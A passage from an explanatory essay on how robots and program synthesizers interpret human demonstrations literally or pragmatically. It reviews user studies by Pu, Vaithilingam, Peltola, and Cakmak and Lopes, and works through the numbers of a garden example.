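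Counting right and wrong predictions is also too crude. A literal owner who allows walking on the grass takes each path half the time, so her expert has no single action to predict. The robot can instead score each expert by the log loss of its predictions. With log loss and η = 1, Hedge's weights are exactly the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives the hedging robot. If the robot predicts by averaging the 16 experts, its total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln 16, or 2.77 nats, however long it watches.

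That limit again applies to predicting her actions, not to inferring what she wants. The robot can still mistake a literal owner who enjoys her lawn for a teacher. If it wrongly assumes that she has no preference between grass and pavement, nine walks on the grass and one on the pavement raise the odds that she is teaching from even to about 40 to 1.

The robot would learn the person's depth more easily from tasks whose rewards it already knows, as in the garden example, but only if she behaves the same way in later tasks. Literal and pedagogic people often do the same thing, so the robot would probably still need longer than in the matrix game, where one round could separate depth 0 from depth 1.

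## Whether people adapt to the robot they are teaching

The person can also adapt. The people who gave demonstrations on coloured tiles never saw what anyone concluded from their moves, so they had no reason to change them. Someone who sees a robot misinterpret her can try a different demonstration, which may reduce the mismatch even if the robot stays the same.

In the garden, the results then depend on how soon an owner starts to teach. On the shortcut across the lawn, the literal robot averages 4 points per garden with any owner. The pragmatic robot averages 2.5 until she starts to teach and 4.5 afterwards. If she starts after five gardens, the pragmatic robot is 7.5 points behind the literal one by then. It gains back half a point per garden, so it catches up after 20 gardens in all, but it never catches up if she never realises how it interprets her.

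### Teaching a computer by example

The best evidence on whether people adapt comes from program synthesis, in which software writes a short program from a user's examples. Several programs usually fit the same examples. A literal synthesizer discards the programs that don't fit and treats the rest as equally likely. A pragmatic synthesizer also accounts for which examples a helpful user would have chosen for each program.

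*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of text strings. Suppose a user can give the strings 0, 00, 01 or 001, and she gives 01. Two of the four candidate patterns match it. Pattern A is one or more 0s followed by exactly one 1, and pattern B is one or more 0s followed by zero or more 1s. The literal synthesizer gives each a probability of 1/2.

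The pragmatic synthesizer assumes that her chance of picking an example is proportional to the probability a literal synthesizer would assign to the right pattern after seeing it. With A in mind, she would give 01 in 60% of cases and 001 in the rest. With B in mind, she could also give 0 or 00, and 00 matches no other candidate, so she would give 01 in only 21% of cases. Given 01, the pragmatic synthesizer therefore assigns A a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.21), or 0.74.

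### Chickens, pigs and pebbles

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) had 48 people describe patterns to a literal robot and a pragmatic one. Each of the 17,976 possible patterns filled a 7 × 7 grid with coloured chickens, coloured pigs and plain pebbles. Participants placed one symbol at a time on an empty grid and saw the robot's best guess at the whole pattern after each one. They described the same ten patterns to both robots, and the order of the robots was random.

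People needed 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77% of them found the pragmatic robot easier to communicate with. They also seem to have adapted to it more. In the fitted regression, the number of symbols fell from about 6.0 on the first pattern to 4.7 on the tenth with the pragmatic robot, but only from 8.3 to 7.9 with the literal one. The difference between these rates of improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p < 0.07). If this difference is real, practice widened the gap between the robots.

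Participants changed what they showed depending on the robot. With the pragmatic robot, they could mark the corners of a pattern and let the robot infer its size. With the literal robot, they also had to place pebbles outside the pattern to rule out larger ones. They could teach the literal robot this way, but it took more symbols.

A simulated teacher did much better with the literal robot than people did, needing 3.5 fewer symbols per pattern. This teacher, the theory's pedagogic human, did not do significantly worse with the literal robot than with the pragmatic one. Pu and colleagues conclude that people intuitively assume a pragmatic listener and struggle when that assumption is wrong. A simpler possibility is that people can't work out which of 49 squares would eliminate the most of the nearly 18,000 patterns.

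They also describe people's efficiency with the pragmatic robot as indistinguishable from the simulated teacher's, which is too strong. The test compared averages for only ten patterns, and other figures in the paper suggest that people needed about 5.3 symbols and the simulated teacher about 3.3.

### Regular expressions with and without counterexamples

Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, ran a similar comparison with 30 people, mostly graduate students. Each participant taught four of 350 possible patterns of 0s and 1s to both a literal and a pragmatic synthesizer, without knowing which was which, and saw the synthesizer's current guess after every example. Half the participants could give only strings that matched the pattern, while the other half could also give strings that didn't.

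| Examples allowed | Pragmatic synthesizer | Literal synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 57 of 60 tasks (95%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Matching strings and counterexamples | 59 of 60 (98%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |

The abstract gives 51% for the literal synthesizer with matching strings only, but the counts work out to 48%. Across both groups, participants gave a median of two examples per task to the pragmatic synthesizer and five to the literal one. The pragmatic synthesizer needed significantly fewer examples whether or not counterexamples were allowed.

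Users could not have prevented many of the literal synthesizer's failures. In 14 of the 60 tasks without counterexamples, participants gave it every matching string they could and it still guessed wrong. A pattern broader than the intended one matches all the same strings, so no matching string can rule it out. Once people could give counterexamples, they nearly always succeeded.

People who had that option used it differently with the two synthesizers. With the pragmatic synthesizer, their first three examples were all matching strings in 80% of tasks, compared with 48% with the literal one. Ten of the 15 said they needed more counterexamples for the literal synthesizer. So they noticed the difference and adapted, though several found counterexamples hard to think of.

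When teaching failed, people didn't always know what to change. Five participants blamed their own examples for the literal synthesizer's mistakes, but all five successfully taught the same pattern to the pragmatic one. Six wanted to repeat an example, some for emphasis and others out of spite, although a literal synthesizer learns nothing from repetition. The people who walked back and forth over safe tiles may also have been trying to add emphasis.

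### How much of the gain comes from expecting a teacher

The literal robot in Milli and Dragan's theorem is the best response to a human who isn't teaching, while the literal synthesizer in these studies only checks whether an example fits, so the two are not always the same. If a user who isn't teaching picks a matching string at random in the earlier example, she gives 01 half the time for pattern A, which matches two of the four strings, and a quarter of the time for pattern B, which matches all four. The best response to her giving 01 assigns A a probability of 2/3. Most of the increase from 0.50 to 0.74 therefore requires no assumption about teaching, and in this example the robot would rank the same pattern first as the pragmatic synthesizer for every string.

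This makes the contrast between 95% and 48% hard to interpret, because a literal synthesizer that accounted for how many strings each pattern matches might have closed much of the gap.

The objection doesn't apply when people can give counterexamples. Every string is then either a match or a counterexample, so every pattern has the same number of true examples, and examples chosen at random don't favour one pattern that fits them over another. The same is true of the grid, where each of the 49 squares has exactly one correct symbol. In both cases, the literal synthesizer is the best response to someone who picks true examples at random, but people still needed fewer examples with the pragmatic synthesizer.

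A pragmatic reading helped with real teachers here, though it hadn't with the coloured tiles. One likely reason is that wrong guesses do less harm, because the user sees the mistake and can permanently rule it out with a single well-chosen example. On the tiles, the robot had to judge from one finished demonstration. An example is also either true or false of a program, whereas the tile models gave every route some probability under every reward function, so errors in those probabilities could mislead the robot.

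All the participants in these studies were trying to communicate, so the results are evidence about what a pragmatic robot gains with teachers but not what it loses with people who aren't teaching. Those people may find it harder to adapt, because they would first have to notice that the robot was drawing conclusions from choices they hadn't meant as messages.

### A learner that expects its user to steer

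Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, studied people who answer a system's questions. The user has a target word in mind, and the system asks whether various words are relevant to it, one at a time. The system scores higher when it asks about more relevant words. A naive user, who is literal in the sense used here, answers according to each word's relevance, while a planning user answers according to which words the system will ask about next.

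A naive user and a planning user can give opposite answers to the same question. In an illustration with ten options in a row, the system first asks about an option that a naive user would accept only 6% of the time. A planning user accepts it because a "yes" makes the system more likely to ask next about options near the best one. Her answer is wrong if taken literally, but it helps the system find what she wants.

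Looking one question ahead, she chooses answer y with probability

P(y) ∝ exp(β · expected relevance of the next word after y)

where the expected relevance assumes a literal learner. A pragmatic learner uses this formula to interpret her answers. It can learn very quickly from a perfect planner. With two unrelated options, one answer tells it which is better, because she says "yes" to the better option and "no" to the other. If a naive user would accept the better option only 60% of the time, the same learner draws the wrong conclusion from 40% of her answers about it.

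Peltola and colleagues simulated 100 searches, each with 100 words and 30 questions. Planning users paired with pragmatic learners did best, followed by planning users with literal learners and then naive users with literal learners. Naive users with pragmatic learners did worst. This ranking matches the one in Milli and Dragan's theorem.

A third learner mixed the two models as Milli and Dragan's mixture robot did, but here α was the weight on planning. It assumed at first that every value of α between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and it estimated α along with the user's target. With each kind of user, it did about as well as the learner built for that kind.

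Ten students and researchers then tried the mixture learner and the literal one. Each participant used each learner to search for 20 target words, answering 15 questions per search, and didn't know which learner was asking. The mixture learner asked about more relevant words, and its lead was statistically significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01).

Milli and Dragan's mixture robot had gained nothing from real demonstrations, but it used one value of α for everyone. This learner estimated α from each user's answers, and users could see how an answer affected the next question. Either difference might explain the better result. The study had no purely pragmatic learner, so its results don't show whether the gain came from hedging or just from allowing for planning. A higher score also doesn't prove that people were steering, since the mixture might have suited their answers for some other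 reason.

### Keeping the robot simple and helping the person

Milli and Dragan argue that making a robot more pragmatic depends on fragile assumptions about people, so it may be better to help people become more pedagogic. Simpler robots might be the better choice if people found them easier to teach. They offer this as a direction for research and didn't test it.

The studies of program synthesis are evidence against the idea that a literal robot is easier to teach. Most people found the pragmatic robot easier in the grid study. In the study of regular expressions, 87% of participants preferred the pragmatic synthesizer, and participants reported less mental effort and frustration with it. The literal synthesizer follows a simpler rule, but it picks at random among all the patterns that still fit, so its guesses are hard to predict. Being able to predict the guesses matters more to a user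 than the simplicity of the rule. Peltola and colleagues also stress that a good teacher must be able to understand and predict the learner.

A robot can be simple and still behave pragmatically. In their 2024 paper, Pu and colleagues simulated conversations between a pedagogic user and a pragmatic synthesizer, then combined the synthesizer's preferences into one fixed ranking of all the patterns. In use, the system discards the patterns that don't fit and returns the highest-ranked one left, without reasoning about the user. In a study with eight people, it found the right pattern 94% of the time, compared with 66% for a literal synthesizer.

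They prove that some fixed ranking orders the patterns as full pragmatic reasoning does whenever the user gives a single example. A similar equivalence holds in the garden. A literal robot that starts with a probability of 1/6 that grass is allowed, instead of 1/2, moves to 1/11 after one walk on the pavement, exactly as the pragmatic robot does. After three such walks, its probability is 1/41 and the pragmatic robot's is 1/1,001, so the shortcut is only approximate with more evidence. At least after the first walk, this literal robot also makes the same mistake as the pragmatic robot when the owner is literal.

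Some evidence suggests that people can learn to teach a literal robot better. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) designed an algorithm that picks demonstrations for a robot using inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm tracks which reward functions are still possible and chooses the starting point whose route should rule out the most. In simulations, a robot that saw routes from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to match one taught by the algorithm on two navigation tasks, and about 8 times as many on two others.

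The best starting points are those where the choice between routes is close. In one task, dark squares used ten times as much battery as light ones. Suppose the robot doesn't know this ratio. If a person takes 15 light squares instead of 5 dark ones, the robot learns only that dark squares use more than 3 times as much battery. If she takes 18 light squares instead of 2 dark ones, the robot learns that the ratio is above 9. If she then takes 2 dark squares instead of 22 light ones, it learns that the ratio is below 11.

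Cakmak and Lopes explained this idea to some of the people they recruited online and left the others to teach as they liked. Each person taught one task by clicking on a starting square, and the program drew the best route from there. The people who were given the explanation gave more informative demonstrations.

This kind of teaching also avoids the mismatch between a pedagogic human and a literal robot. The teacher chooses an informative starting point but then takes the route she would normally take from there, so a robot that interprets only the route is right to take it literally. A pragmatic robot could also learn from her choice of starting point, but the literal robot makes no mistake by ignoring it. The experiment made this easy by drawing the route for her. Someone who has to guide a robot arm herself might exaggerate the movement too, and the literal robot could then misread it.

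Better ways to give information can help as much as better advice. In the study of regular expressions, allowing counterexamples doubled the literal synthesizer's success rate without changing how it reasoned, but it meant more work for the user. None of these studies compared users who saw the robot's guesses with users who didn't, so they don't show how much that feedback contributed.

In the garden, a short request from the robot might be enough to turn a literal owner into a pedagogic one, such as "If I'm allowed on the grass, please walk on it." If the request works, it reduces the literal robot's expected log loss by more than twice as much as then replacing that robot with a pragmatic one would. The request helps the literal robot even if only a few owners follow it, whereas switching to the pragmatic robot helps only if most owners do.
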